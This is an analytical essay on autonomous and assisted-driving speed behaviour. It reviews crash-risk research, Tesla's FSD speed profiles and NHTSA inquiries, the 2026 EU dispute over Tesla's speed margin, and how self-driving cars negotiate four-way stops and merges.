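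Many of the slow cars in Solomon's study were also slowing down to turn in front of faster traffic, because his highways had junctions and driveways. When West and Dunn (1971) left turning vehicles out of a later set of crashes, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. The risk to a farm truck turning left across a highway is a poor guide to the risk to a Waymo cruising steadily at 65 mph. Julie Cirillo found a similar curve in 1968 on interstates, where nobody turns into a driveway, but she studied only the kinds of collision between vehicles that differences in speed are most likely to cause, and left out drivers who ran off the road alone.

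Kloeden, Ponte and McLean (2001) avoided the problem of estimated speeds by reconstructing how fast 83 cars had been travelling before crashes that injured someone on rural roads in South Australia. They compared these speeds with those of 830 cars that had not crashed. The risk of such a crash more than doubled at 10 km/h (about 6 mph) above the average speed. Drivers below the average had a lower risk, with no sign of the increase at low speeds that a U-shaped curve would show.

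This is better evidence than Solomon's, though the sample is small and the roads were not busy American freeways. Like Solomon's, it doesn't count a slow car that causes two others to collide as they change lanes and then drives on without crashing. Someone who calls a Waymo a rolling obstacle might have this problem in mind, and a good safety record for Waymo's own cars wouldn't entirely address their concern.

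### Lave and the spread of speeds

In *Speeding, Coordination, and the 55 MPH Limit* (1985), the economist Charles Lave compared death rates across American states for several types of highway. Death rates seemed to be higher where speeds varied more, which he measured by the gap between the average driver's speed and that of fast drivers. Once he accounted for this variation, he found no clear relation between average speed and deaths. He concluded that "variance kills, not speed", and that a speed limit should mainly help drivers to coordinate.

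In 1989, other economists replied in the same journal. Levy and Asch, and separately Fowles and Loeb, found that average speed also mattered. In 2002, Gary Davis raised the more basic objection that a pattern in averages for whole roads or states does not necessarily hold for individual drivers.

Roads with more varied speeds can have a higher average risk even if each driver's risk depends only on his own speed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that risk is 60 at 55 mph, 100 at 65 mph and 170 at 75 mph. In one state everyone drives at 65, so the average risk is 100. In another, half drive at 55 and half at 75, so the average speed is the same but the average risk is 115. A researcher comparing the two states would find that risk rises with speed variance, even though the slow drivers have the lowest risk and don't increase anyone else's.

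Even if Lave was right, his result doesn't favour speeding in particular, because drivers can reduce the spread of speeds by all going at 65 mph as well as by all going at 75. A single car in 75 mph traffic can reduce the spread only by matching that speed, which is why the argument appeals to developers. A regulator deciding what a fleet of many thousands of cars may do also has to consider everyone driving at 65.

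### The average speed of all traffic

The power model describes what happens when the average changes. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed it from the effects of changes in speed limits, and the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik later tested it against many more studies. For fatal crashes, Nilsson's version is:

fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (new average speed ÷ old average speed)⁴

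If the average speed on a freeway rises from 65 to 75 mph, the model predicts about 1.8 times as many fatal crashes, since (75/65)⁴ ≈ 1.77. Elvik's 2009 estimate of the exponent for rural roads and freeways was 4.1, which gives almost the same answer. His estimate for urban roads was 2.6, with much more uncertainty. With that exponent, a rise from 30 to 35 mph would increase fatal crashes by about half.

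The model relates fatal crashes to the average speed of all traffic, so its 1.8-fold increase from 65 to 75 mph can't be applied to a single Waymo that speeds up by that much. If one car in a thousand slows from 75 to 65 mph and nobody else reacts, the average falls by 0.01 mph and the model predicts about 0.05% fewer fatal crashes. If one car in ten does so, the average falls to 74 mph and the model predicts about 5% fewer. But those slower cars would also widen the spread of speeds and cause a lot of overtaking. The model leaves out that effect, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the 5% reduction would remain.

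A law-abiding car may also slow down the drivers behind it, especially if they can't pass. Suppose that on a single-lane city street 5% of cars keep to the limit, everyone else speeds when they can, and cars travel in groups of ten with no overtaking. About 24% of cars will then be law-abiding or stuck behind one that is. Some of the drivers behind might tailgate, but speeds within the group vary less than before, so Lave's argument and the power model both favour keeping to the limit here. On a freeway with four lanes, most drivers pass the law-abiding car.

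Moran (2025), in *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit*, argues for obeying the speed limit on city streets. Moran, a planning scholar who lives in San Francisco, writes that he feels less anxious on the pavement or in the cycle lane when a Waymo is nearby, because the cars stop at stop signs and drive at speeds at which a person is far more likely to survive a collision. This is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the effect on other drivers, but it considers pedestrians and cyclists, who are easy to forget when the argument is about keeping up with traffic.

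Dolgov's claim therefore has some support on a busy freeway where nearly everyone is going 10 mph faster, but very little on a street with pedestrians. Even on the freeway, the research doesn't show that matching the traffic is safer overall. A car that speeds up is overtaken less often, but at 75 mph it has a third more kinetic energy than at 65 and needs more distance to stop. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare crashes among all traffic on similar stretches of freeway with more and fewer cars keeping to the speed limit.

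### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla has let its software exceed the speed limit, and has changed how drivers control this. In earlier versions of FSD, drivers set the offset from the speed limit. Version 14, released in October 2025, replaced the offset with speed profiles. According to the release notes reproduced in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* (2025), FSD determines the speed from the driver's profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. Drivers change the profile with the scroll wheel, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds.

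Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, briefly defines the five profiles. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, from Larry's World, describes a columnist's tests, which give some idea of what three of them do in practice.

| Profile | Tesla's definition | What the columnist found |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit | The only profile that stayed within the limit |
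| Chill | Uses slower lanes, with few lane changes | Likely to exceed the limit by a couple of mph |
| Standard | Drives at "normal speed" and matches the flow of traffic | 5 to 10 mph over the limit |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes | Faster than Standard |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes still | Faster than Standard |

These observations come from one person's drives, and Tesla can change the speeds in any update. Still, Sloth, named after an animal known for laziness, is the only profile that Tesla defines by the legal limit. "Normal speed" in the Standard profile evidently means what other drivers do, which is a descriptive norm.

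Sloth is also the default profile. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that Tesla wanted to avoid alarming new users with a car that speeds soon after they switch on FSD, and that the slower default might also help with regulators. Once the driver picks another profile, the car uses that one on later trips.

Some owners who are happy to speed dislike the new system. A writer for Electrek (2026) used to set his car to 10 km/h over the limit and considered this a great feature. He now keeps it in Standard, which is usually closest to the speed he wants, but he can no longer tell the car how far above the limit he is comfortable going. This also matters legally, because Tesla still holds the driver responsible for the car's speed. According to the copy of the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the software's speed may differ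 from the limit and "the driver is responsible for controlling the vehicle speed at all times". The driver can still brake or switch FSD off, but can't set a maximum in advance, such as 5 mph over the limit.

Police treat the person in the driver's seat as the driver. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that owners are getting speeding tickets while using FSD. It describes one ticketed driver in Colorado who blamed the software, and whose case the police publicised as a warning.

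### The investigation of 2025 and the Mad Max inquiry

On 7 October 2025, as version 14 was rolling out, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there.

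These violations do not include speeding. NHTSA wrote that the driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law, and that it would therefore look in particular at whether FSD sometimes acts too unexpectedly for the driver to supervise it. A sudden swerve into an oncoming lane fits this description much better than driving steadily at 75 mph in a 65 mph zone, which the driver has plenty of time to notice and correct.

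Later that month Tesla introduced Mad Max, a name it had first used for a mode in 2018, before FSD was available. Cars in this mode were soon reported speeding and rolling through stop signs, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Tesla reposted a description of the car weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace", Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA confirmed that it had contacted the company for more information and repeated that the human driver is responsible for obeying traffic law.

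The larger investigation has moved slowly. In December NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which cited 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the manufacturer and 4 media reports. Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compares the 62 complaints with the 58 reports in October, but 14 of those 58 weren't complaints, so complaints rose from 44 to 62.

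The questions define the alleged defect as a wrong response to "traffic signals, signs, and/or lane markings", or a failure to warn the driver properly. The examples are red lights, railway crossings, wrong-way driving and improper use of lanes. NHTSA could stretch this definition to cover speeding, since speed limits are posted on signs, but it did not list speeding or ask about the profiles by name.

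Tesla asked for more time because its search for possible violations had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, it expected to analyse only ten relevant incidents a week. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most answers from 19 January to 23 February. In March, Electrek described the investigation as still running. NHTSA had just upgraded a separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. As of late 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had upgraded or closed the traffic-law investigation, or that the Mad Max inquiry had led to a recall or a separate formal investigation.

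### Why a recall for rolling stops but not for speeding?

Both features broke traffic law by design, and drivers enabled both by choosing a profile. Yet Tesla recalled the rolling stop within weeks of first meeting with NHTSA, while Mad Max led only to a request for information when it appeared. The explanations below are inferences, and NHTSA has not given any of them as a reason.

The driver's legal responsibility can't be the explanation, although NHTSA stressed it in its statement on Mad Max. FSD was also a driver-assistance system in 2022, and the driver was just as responsible for a rolling stop.

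The difference can't be that speeding is more common than rolling stops, either. In NHTSA's own survey, 68% of traffic on limited-access roads exceeded the limit, while 86% of drivers with no cross traffic failed to stop fully at the junctions Feest studied. Nor is speeding less dangerous. After detecting someone, a car doing 80 mph on a freeway needs much more distance to stop than a car rolling at 5.6 mph, which can stop within a few metres.

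A better possible explanation is that carmakers have always sold cars that can speed, as Brad Templeton pointed out when he criticised the 2022 recall. If NHTSA declared selectable speeding a defect, it would have to explain why cruise control is different. It could say that cruise control holds a speed the driver picked while version 14 works out the speed itself, but that distinction would be new and would worry other manufacturers. Rolling through stop signs raised no such problem, because no comparable feature on ordinary cars did this for the driver.

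The driver can also supervise speed more easily than rolling stops. The car displays its speed continuously, and a driver who dislikes it has time to change the profile or brake. A rolling stop is over in a couple of seconds, and by the time the driver is sure that the car won't stop, it has usually passed the line. This difference is consistent with the 2025 investigation's emphasis on unexpected manoeuvres. The argument is weaker for the Mad Max profile, because quick lane changes at high speed give the driver less time to react.

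Dolgov's argument might also make NHTSA hesitate to require a car to drive more slowly than everyone around it. That could protect the Standard profile, which follows the traffic, but it doesn't protect Mad Max, which Tesla describes as quicker than Hurry. A car that weaves past everyone else is on the fast side of Solomon's curve, where even his critics agree that the risk is high.

Timing may explain some of the contrast. Tesla's rolling-stop feature had been in use for fifteen months before the company agreed to recall it, whereas NHTSA began asking about Mad Max in the month it appeared. An inquiry is an early step, and the agency may have lost some of its capacity to take later ones. Engadget reports that cuts in early 2025 removed three people from its small automated-vehicle safety team. NHTSA still opened an investigation of nearly 2.9 million cars that October, and it had acted on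 speed before, when the 2023 recall covered poor responses to changes in the speed limit. By late 2026, Mad Max had been available for about a year, so timing was becoming a less convincing explanation.

The precedent of cruise control and the driver's ability to see the speed seem to explain the most, but both depend on there being a driver. A newer case involves Tesla's Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the file it opened on 9 October, covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The evidence so far is thin and includes three links to videos.

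NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate a petition's allegation that Tesla robotaxis speed near schools. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls this a probe, but no investigation has begun. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide, which puts the deadline at about 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. If the allegation is true, NHTSA can't reply that the human behind the wheel is responsible, and Tesla will find it hard to argue that a car passing a school needed to keep up with traffic.

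## The European dispute over Tesla's speed margin in 2026

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect. In the European Union, an authority must approve a driver-assistance system before anyone can use it. When Tesla brought FSD to Europe, regulators therefore had to decide in advance whether the software could exceed speed limits, and they disagreed.

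### Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed

According to a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE, Tesla offers two functions in Europe, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed, instead of its American speed profiles.

Speed Offset is a percentage that the driver chooses in advance. The car adds it to whatever limit it has detected:

maximum speed = detected limit × (1 + offset)

Until November 2026, drivers could choose a margin of up to 50%, which raised the maximum to 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), explained that the car keeps adapting its speed to the situation below that maximum, rather than holding the maximum as it would under cruise control. On Finnish motorways, the car cannot go above 120 km/h, the highest limit in the country.

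With Contextual Max Speed, the software raises the maximum speed itself, using what the cameras see, which can include the speed of other vehicles. Traficom describes this as adapting to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. In *Article 39*, its safety file for the European application, Tesla asks that FSD be free to drive at "the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions" in certain cases, even above the detected limit. If the car has correctly read a limit of 50 km/h and everyone around it is doing 60, it should stay at 50 under Traficom's description, but Tesla's wording could allow 60.

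### From Dutch approval to a European vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval rules. This article lets a national authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe and clean as those requirements demand. In explaining its decision, RDW noted that Ford had already used Article 39 for a hands-free motorway driving system.

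The approval was provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognise it. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania and Slovenia had done so by 29 September, according to Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026). Nine countries had recognised it by early November.

To authorise FSD across the EU, the European Commission needs a favourable vote from the member states in its Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote yes. Germany has nearly a fifth of the population and Sweden little more than 2%. If Germany votes no, Tesla can lose other countries totalling no more than about 16% of the population.

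The Danish road authority told Reuters that if the vote fails, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will end too. If the vote succeeds, the Commission will have to change the general rules to accommodate the technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use it. The committee's decision on speeding could therefore affect far more cars than Tesla's.

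### The case for a margin

RDW's public explanations of the approval do not discuss the speed functions, but make a general case for safety. In April, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because the car monitors the driver strictly. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, called FSD "at least as safe as" those systems. RDW had tested the system for more than 3,000 hours and checked Tesla's data from European roads. It added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents", a term it did not define.

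That distance is too short to say much about serious crashes. At about five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, roughly the Dutch rate, ordinary traffic would have about 0.1 deaths over 24 million kilometres. RDW also did not report how many of these drivers used Speed Offset.

Traficom, which had discussed the offset with RDW, Tesla and other authorities, gave two reasons for it. The first is safety. If the car reads a limit that is too low, it may drive too slowly for the road, so the driver needs some room to correct it. The second is traffic flow. Tesla argued, as Google's Dmitri Dolgov had in 2014, that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers speed. Crash research hardly supports this claim in towns.

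An offset is a poor fix for a misread sign. If the car reads 30 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, even a 50% offset lets it go only 45, and the same setting permits speeding wherever the car reads the sign correctly. A driver who notices the mistake can press the accelerator instead. The traffic-flow argument better supports Contextual Max Speed, which responds to other cars, than a driver's 50% offset, which applies even on an empty street. Traficom acknowledged that the offset makes deliberate speeding possible. Its senior specialist, Jukka Juhola, added that speeding is very common in Finland and may therefore become very common among FSD users.

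Denmark and Estonia relied on the driver's responsibility. A Danish spokesperson told Reuters that drivers using FSD are fully responsible for keeping to the speed limit. An Estonian official said that speeding remained a concern, but that the country had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible. Estonia had not decided how to vote in the committee. In June, the Czech transport ministry also had doubts about how the system handles speed limits, including how the software matches traffic when its confidence in the limit is low. The ministry later recognised the approval after receiving more technical documents and information on operating experience.

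### Sweden's objection

Five days after the Dutch approval, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency wrote in an email that he was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla let FSD speed, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘FSD’ faces EU regulator skepticism over speeding, safety concerns*. On 30 April a separate body, the Swedish Transport Administration, argued in a letter to the EU committee that if automated systems systematically drove above the limit, this could weaken traffic law and sacrifice some of the safety that automation is supposed to bring. The administration recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the feature. The Transport Agency, which represents Sweden on the committee, was still working out its position in June.

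Much of this argument depends on the word "systematically". As Traficom noted, drivers can also set cruise control above the limit. But a driver who sets it to 110 km/h has chosen a speed for one road, and has to slow down when the limit drops to 50. With a 10% offset, the car slows to 55 on its own. This is safer than cruise control that the driver forgets to adjust, but it also means that a single setting makes the car exceed the limit on every road.

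The claim that this would weaken respect for speed limits is a prediction, and attitudes to speeding differ between countries. In Electrek's *Sweden tells EU to reject Tesla ‘FSD’ unless speeding is removed*, the writer recalls people in Copenhagen suggesting that he take a test drive into Sweden but warning him to keep to the limit there. This is only an anecdote, but a margin that seems normal to drivers in one member state may not seem normal to those in another.

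### Does Speed Offset break UN Regulation 171?

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent non-profit organisation, objected on legal grounds in a press release of 29 September 2026, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*. It asked the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions but claimed a direct breach only for Speed Offset.

UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for driver-assistance systems, and the EU applies it when approving cars. ETSC relies on clause 5.3.7.4.9, which Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* gives in Czech. In translation, the clause says the system must not allow the driver to set a default deviation that would make the maximum speed exceed the determined limit.

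Speed Offset, as RDW approved it in April, seems to be exactly the kind of setting the clause prohibits. The driver set a percentage, and the car applied it to each new limit, which put the maximum speed above that limit. The driver's responsibility doesn't exempt the feature from the clause. Regulation 171 covers systems that a human supervises, so its drafters knew that the driver would be responsible and still prohibited the setting.

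Tesla could avoid the clause with an exemption under Article 39. Its file requests five exemptions from Regulation 171, including ones for hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts itself, but none mentions Speed Offset. The closest is the request to drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic, but this concerns a maximum that the software adjusts, not one that the driver sets, and Tesla's supporting study covers only the software's adjustments. ETSC also maintains that the exemptions in the Dutch approval do not include the offset, Marie Mannes of Reuters reported in *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD*. RDW did not immediately respond to her.

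Based on the wording and exemptions that are public, ETSC appears to be right about Speed Offset, but it could still be wrong in two ways. RDW withholds some details of its approvals as commercially sensitive, so it may have granted an exemption that Tesla's list doesn't show. It may also have applied a different version of the regulation. Tesla's requests refer to the 01 series of amendments, and ETSC had asked in an April letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), how far RDW had also considered the forthcoming 02 series.

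ETSC objects to Contextual Max Speed on different grounds, because Tesla did request an exemption for that function. ETSC accepts that road layout, markings and infrastructure can help a car work out the limit, but it argues that speeding cars are not a reliable guide to the legal speed. It told Europa Press that the function treats other drivers' violations as a justification for the car's own.

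The speed of other cars can provide some evidence of the limit. Suppose the software can't tell whether a street's limit is 30 or 50 km/h, and traffic is moving at 36. Thirty is the better guess, even though it implies that most of those drivers are speeding slightly. But a car that used traffic only to identify the limit would then drive at 30. If it drives at 36, it is following a descriptive norm, whatever the legal limit. On a street where people routinely drive at 45 in a 30 zone, the software will guess the wrong limit.

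### What Johanna.be found in Brussels

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD in a new Model 3 between 20 and 22 July, driving about 400 km. According to Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*, the systematic part of the test included 29 road segments in the Brussels region with a 30 km/h limit, some of which the team drove several times. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of the segments (55%).

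Johanna.be calculated the figure of 44 km/h that appeared in most reports by averaging the highest speeds the car reached on each of the 16 segments where it broke the limit. The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels* wrongly describes it as the car's average speed on those segments. The car may have spent much of its time there going slower, and the figure leaves out the 13 segments where it kept to the limit.

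The testers had set Speed Offset to 0% and switched Contextual Max Speed off, so neither function explains these speeds. The car often read the 30 km/h sign and briefly showed it on the screen, but then displayed 50 km/h as the valid limit and drove accordingly. The screen showed the wrong limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h segments. The mistake seems to occur after the car reads the sign. FSD combines camera images with map data, so an outdated map may have overridden the sign. Auto.cz lists the driving mode as Standard, the name of one of the American profiles, but the incorrect 50 km/h limit is a simpler explanation for most of the excess speed.

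A driver who trusts the screen in such a zone will speed without meaning to. In Emirates 24/7's *Tesla FSD misreads speed limits, exceeds 30 km/h zones and overtakes cyclists*, a Reuters report, Johanna.be compares the display to "a passenger constantly reassuring the driver that the speed limit is 50 km/h". The Flemish transport ministry replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible". That may well be right in law, and the driver can still see the roadside sign. But the approval depends on drivers catching the system's mistakes, and a wrong limit on the screen makes that harder.

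The testers didn't use Speed Offset, but it would have made this error worse. If the car takes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone, a 50% offset raises its maximum speed to 75 km/h. The need to correct misread limits is an argument for an offset only when the car reads them too low, and in Brussels it usually displayed a limit that was too high.

This was a short test of one car and one software version, by a group that wants stricter treatment of cars. It also recorded good behaviour, such as the car often giving way to pedestrians and cyclists of its own accord. Tesla's tests in six other European cities produced much better figures, partly because Tesla counted a test as failed only if the safety driver took over. On "living streets", where pedestrians have priority, Tesla reported 196 passes out of 199. Johanna.be tested FSD in 12 Belgian zones of this type and found that it exceeded the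 20 km/h limit in 5 of them, with an average peak of about 26 km/h. A safety driver might well let a car drive at that speed in an otherwise empty street.

### Tesla's comparison with surrounding traffic

Reuters reported that Tesla had released a study in September showing that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the traffic around them. This is probably the "Max Speed Analysis" in Tesla's Article 39 file, which reaches the same conclusion.

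Tesla randomly selected 708 moments from drives by its European engineering fleet. In each, Contextual Max Speed (which the study calls "vision max speed") had raised the maximum speed above the limit the system had determined, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead or behind. Tesla then compared the car's speed with the median speed of those vehicles and with the speed of the fastest. Excluding traffic slower than 25 km/h left 680 samples. In 668 of these (98%), the car was no faster than the median. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

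These results suggest that the function rarely makes a Tesla the fastest car on the road. But they don't show how often it makes a Tesla speed, because Tesla selected only moments when the car was already above the limit it had determined. That rate can't be calculated unless Tesla reports how many hours or kilometres of driving the samples came from.

Tesla also did not compare the car's speed with the limit on the actual sign. It concludes that the function "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination", but its data can't show whether the car was correcting an error or breaking the limit. For example, if the system has determined a limit of 50 km/h and all the traffic is doing 70, the real limit could be 70, or it could be 50 with everyone speeding. A Tesla doing 70 gets the same good result in both cases.

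The comparison with other vehicles is also easy to pass. If the only other vehicle is directly ahead, the Tesla can't go faster for long without hitting it. If the only other vehicle is following the Tesla at a steady distance, their speeds will match. Tesla could have addressed this by comparing its cars with vehicles they were not following or leading, such as those in the next lane.

Johanna.be's results do not contradict Tesla's study. Johanna.be tested FSD with Contextual Max Speed off, often in free-flowing traffic, and compared the car's speed with the legal limit. Tesla examined moments when Contextual Max Speed was active and other vehicles were nearby, and compared the car's speed with theirs. Neither tested Speed Offset, the function that ETSC considers illegal. Tesla's samples came from its engineering fleet, so they would not show what margins customers choose even if the study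 had covered Speed Offset.

### From 50% to 10%

Germany's position mattered most for the vote. In September, Motori Magazine's *UE blocca l’autorizzazione al Full Self‑Driving di Tesla* reported German reservations about the speed margin, the use of FSD in cities and the driver's responsibility. By November, Germany's reported conditions for support were a smaller margin and an end to the name "Full Self-Driving", which the authorities considered misleading.

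On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in the maximum offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset now also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. In Europe, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

The table shows the effect on two roads. The stopping distances use the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for a supervising human on a dry road.

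| Detected limit | Offset | Maximum speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | None | 30 km/h | 17 m |
| 30 km/h | 10% (new maximum) | 33 km/h | 20 m |
| 30 km/h | 50% (old maximum) | 45 km/h | 30 m |
| 100 km/h | None | 100 km/h | 97 m |
| 100 km/h | 10% (new maximum) | 110 km/h | 113 m |
| 100 km/h | 50% (old maximum) | 150 km/h | 187 m |

Suppose a child steps into the road 18 metres ahead and the software fails to react. At 30 km/h, the supervising driver stops just short of her. At 33 km/h, the car hits her at about 18 km/h. At 45 km/h, the car reaches her before the driver brakes. The new cap removes most, but not all, of the danger that the offset added.

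The 10% cap also removes one of the reasons for having an offset, which is to correct for misread speed limits. A driver whose car reads the limit as 80 km/h on a 100 km/h road needs a margin of 25% to reach the real limit, so 10% is no longer enough to correct even a modest mistake. The remaining margin allows a small amount of ordinary speeding and is closer to the enforcement tolerance that many drivers count on than to a safety measure. In a Brussels street that the car mistakes for a 50 km/h zone, the maximum would now be 55 km/h instead of 75, but most of the remaining excess comes from the wrong limit, which a cap on the offset can't fix.

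The cut does not clearly settle the legal question either. Clause 5.3.7.4.9, as Auto.cz prints it, sets no threshold below which a deviation is acceptable, so a 10% margin breaks it as much as a 50% margin did. The reset may help Tesla more, because a margin that disappears whenever the driver starts the car is arguably no longer a "default", although once set it still applies to every limit the car detects for the rest of the trip. The Swedish Transport Administration had asked Tesla to remove the ability to speed entirely. Contextual Max Speed raises the maximum separately, and capping the driver's offset does not prevent this.

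The member states had expected to vote in October. They still had not voted by 1 December, when ETSC published a *Q&A* (2026) that gave 15 December as a possible date.

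## Four-way stops and merging, where custom decides who goes first

In a 2009 test, one of Google's self-driving cars couldn't get through a four-way stop. It kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward. Richtel and Dougherty (2015) described the test in the New York Times article *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, which the Irish Times syndicated as *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*.

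Speed limits are specific numbers that a developer can choose to obey or exceed. The law is less precise about who goes first at a four-way stop or on a slip road, so drivers work out the rest among themselves.

### Why the waiting car got stuck

By law, every driver at a four-way stop must stop, and whoever arrived first goes first. In California, if two drivers arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. If four arrive together, each has a car on the right, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first, and one driver waves another through or edges out.

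Google's software got stuck in a much more ordinary situation, because it waited for something that the order of arrival doesn't require. The sequence was probably something like this:

1. The Google car arrives first and stops, so it is entitled to go first.
2. A second car arrives from the left. The software waits for it to stand still, since a moving car might be about to enter the junction.
3. The second driver slows to walking pace, or stops and then edges forward, so the software keeps waiting.
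4. The driver sees that the Google car isn't moving, assumes that it is giving up its turn, and goes.
5. Another driver pulls up in the same place and does the same.

The Google car stood still because its software had not determined that the way was clear. Human drivers usually assume that a car standing still at a four-way stop is yielding, so they can go ahead of it without being rude.

By 2015 Google had changed the software so that the car inched forward at four-way stops to show it was taking its turn, while checking for signs that other drivers were letting it go. At 1 mph a car moves nearly half a metre in a second, which other drivers can see. Assuming half a second to react, it can stop within about a quarter of a metre, so it can keep going if the other driver holds back and stop with very little lost if he doesn't.

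A car that stops at a stop sign and then creeps forward when its turn comes hasn't broken any rule, although Fortune (2015) described the new style as "creeping at stop signs", which sounds like the rolling stop that Tesla later had to recall.

Inching can also mislead people. In November 2015 a Google Lexus in Mountain View stopped fully at a red light, signalled right and crept forward to get a better view. The driver behind rolled forward too and hit it at 4 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015). That driver presumably thought the creeping meant the Lexus was leaving.

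### How large a gap the law requires

Section 22107 of the California Vehicle Code forbids drivers from moving left or right on a roadway "until such movement can be made with reasonable safety". They must also signal if the movement may affect another vehicle. The section doesn't give a distance or a number of seconds, so drivers have to judge which gaps are large enough.

An assertive merge can therefore be lawful, unlike a rolling stop. A driver who takes a modest gap, expecting the car behind to ease off a little, may well have moved with reasonable safety, but one who cuts in so closely that the car behind has to brake hard probably has not.

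Software needs a numerical safety margin even where the statute doesn't give one. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), which studies left turns across traffic and entries to roundabouts, measures this margin in seconds. The yielding car should be out of the conflict zone, the area where the two paths cross, before the next car reaches it.

The minimum gap a car will accept makes a large difference in heavy traffic. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour pass at random intervals in the lane it is joining, so the average gap is 3 seconds. About one gap in four is longer than 4 seconds, and about one in fourteen is longer than 8. A car that requires 4 seconds will reject about three gaps on average before it finds one, while a car that requires 8 will reject about thirteen. Real traffic bunches up, so these figures are a rough guide, but a developer who doubles the margin for safety can easily leave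 the car waiting at the end of the slip road.

In 2014, Raj Rajkumar's team at Carnegie Mellon gave members of Congress test drives in a self-driving Cadillac. The car did well until it had to join Interstate 395 and cross three lanes in 150 yards, which takes less than 7 seconds at 45 mph. Its cameras and lasers detected the surrounding traffic, but the software couldn't rely on drivers to make room, and the human minder took over.

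### Merging as a game between two drivers

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps clarify the problem. Suppose a driver on a slip road and a driver in the main lane will reach the same spot at the same time. Each can go or yield. The table gives the seconds each driver loses, with a collision counted as a loss of 1,000 seconds. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the loss from a real collision would usually be far greater.

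| | Lane driver keeps going | Lane driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver goes** | Both lose 1,000 | Merging driver loses 0, lane driver loses 3 |
| **Merging driver yields** | Merging driver loses 6, lane driver loses 0 | Merging driver loses 8, lane driver loses 5 |

There are two stable outcomes, in which one driver goes and the other yields. They are stable because either driver would be worse off if he alone changed his choice. But each driver prefers the outcome in which the other yields. If both yield, they waste time sorting out who goes. Game theorists call this game "chicken".

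A right-of-way rule helps by picking one of the stable outcomes in advance. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) compares a planner that includes such rules with one that doesn't. At a simulated junction with yield signs, a car with priority goes first if its planner includes the rules and yields otherwise.

Custom decides who goes first where the written rule is vague or people ignore it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, suggest that a four-way stop can be modelled as a game with a leader, in which the first car to arrive chooses and the next one responds. In many other situations it is unclear who leads, so they model the drivers as responding to each other's plans in turn until neither would change their own.

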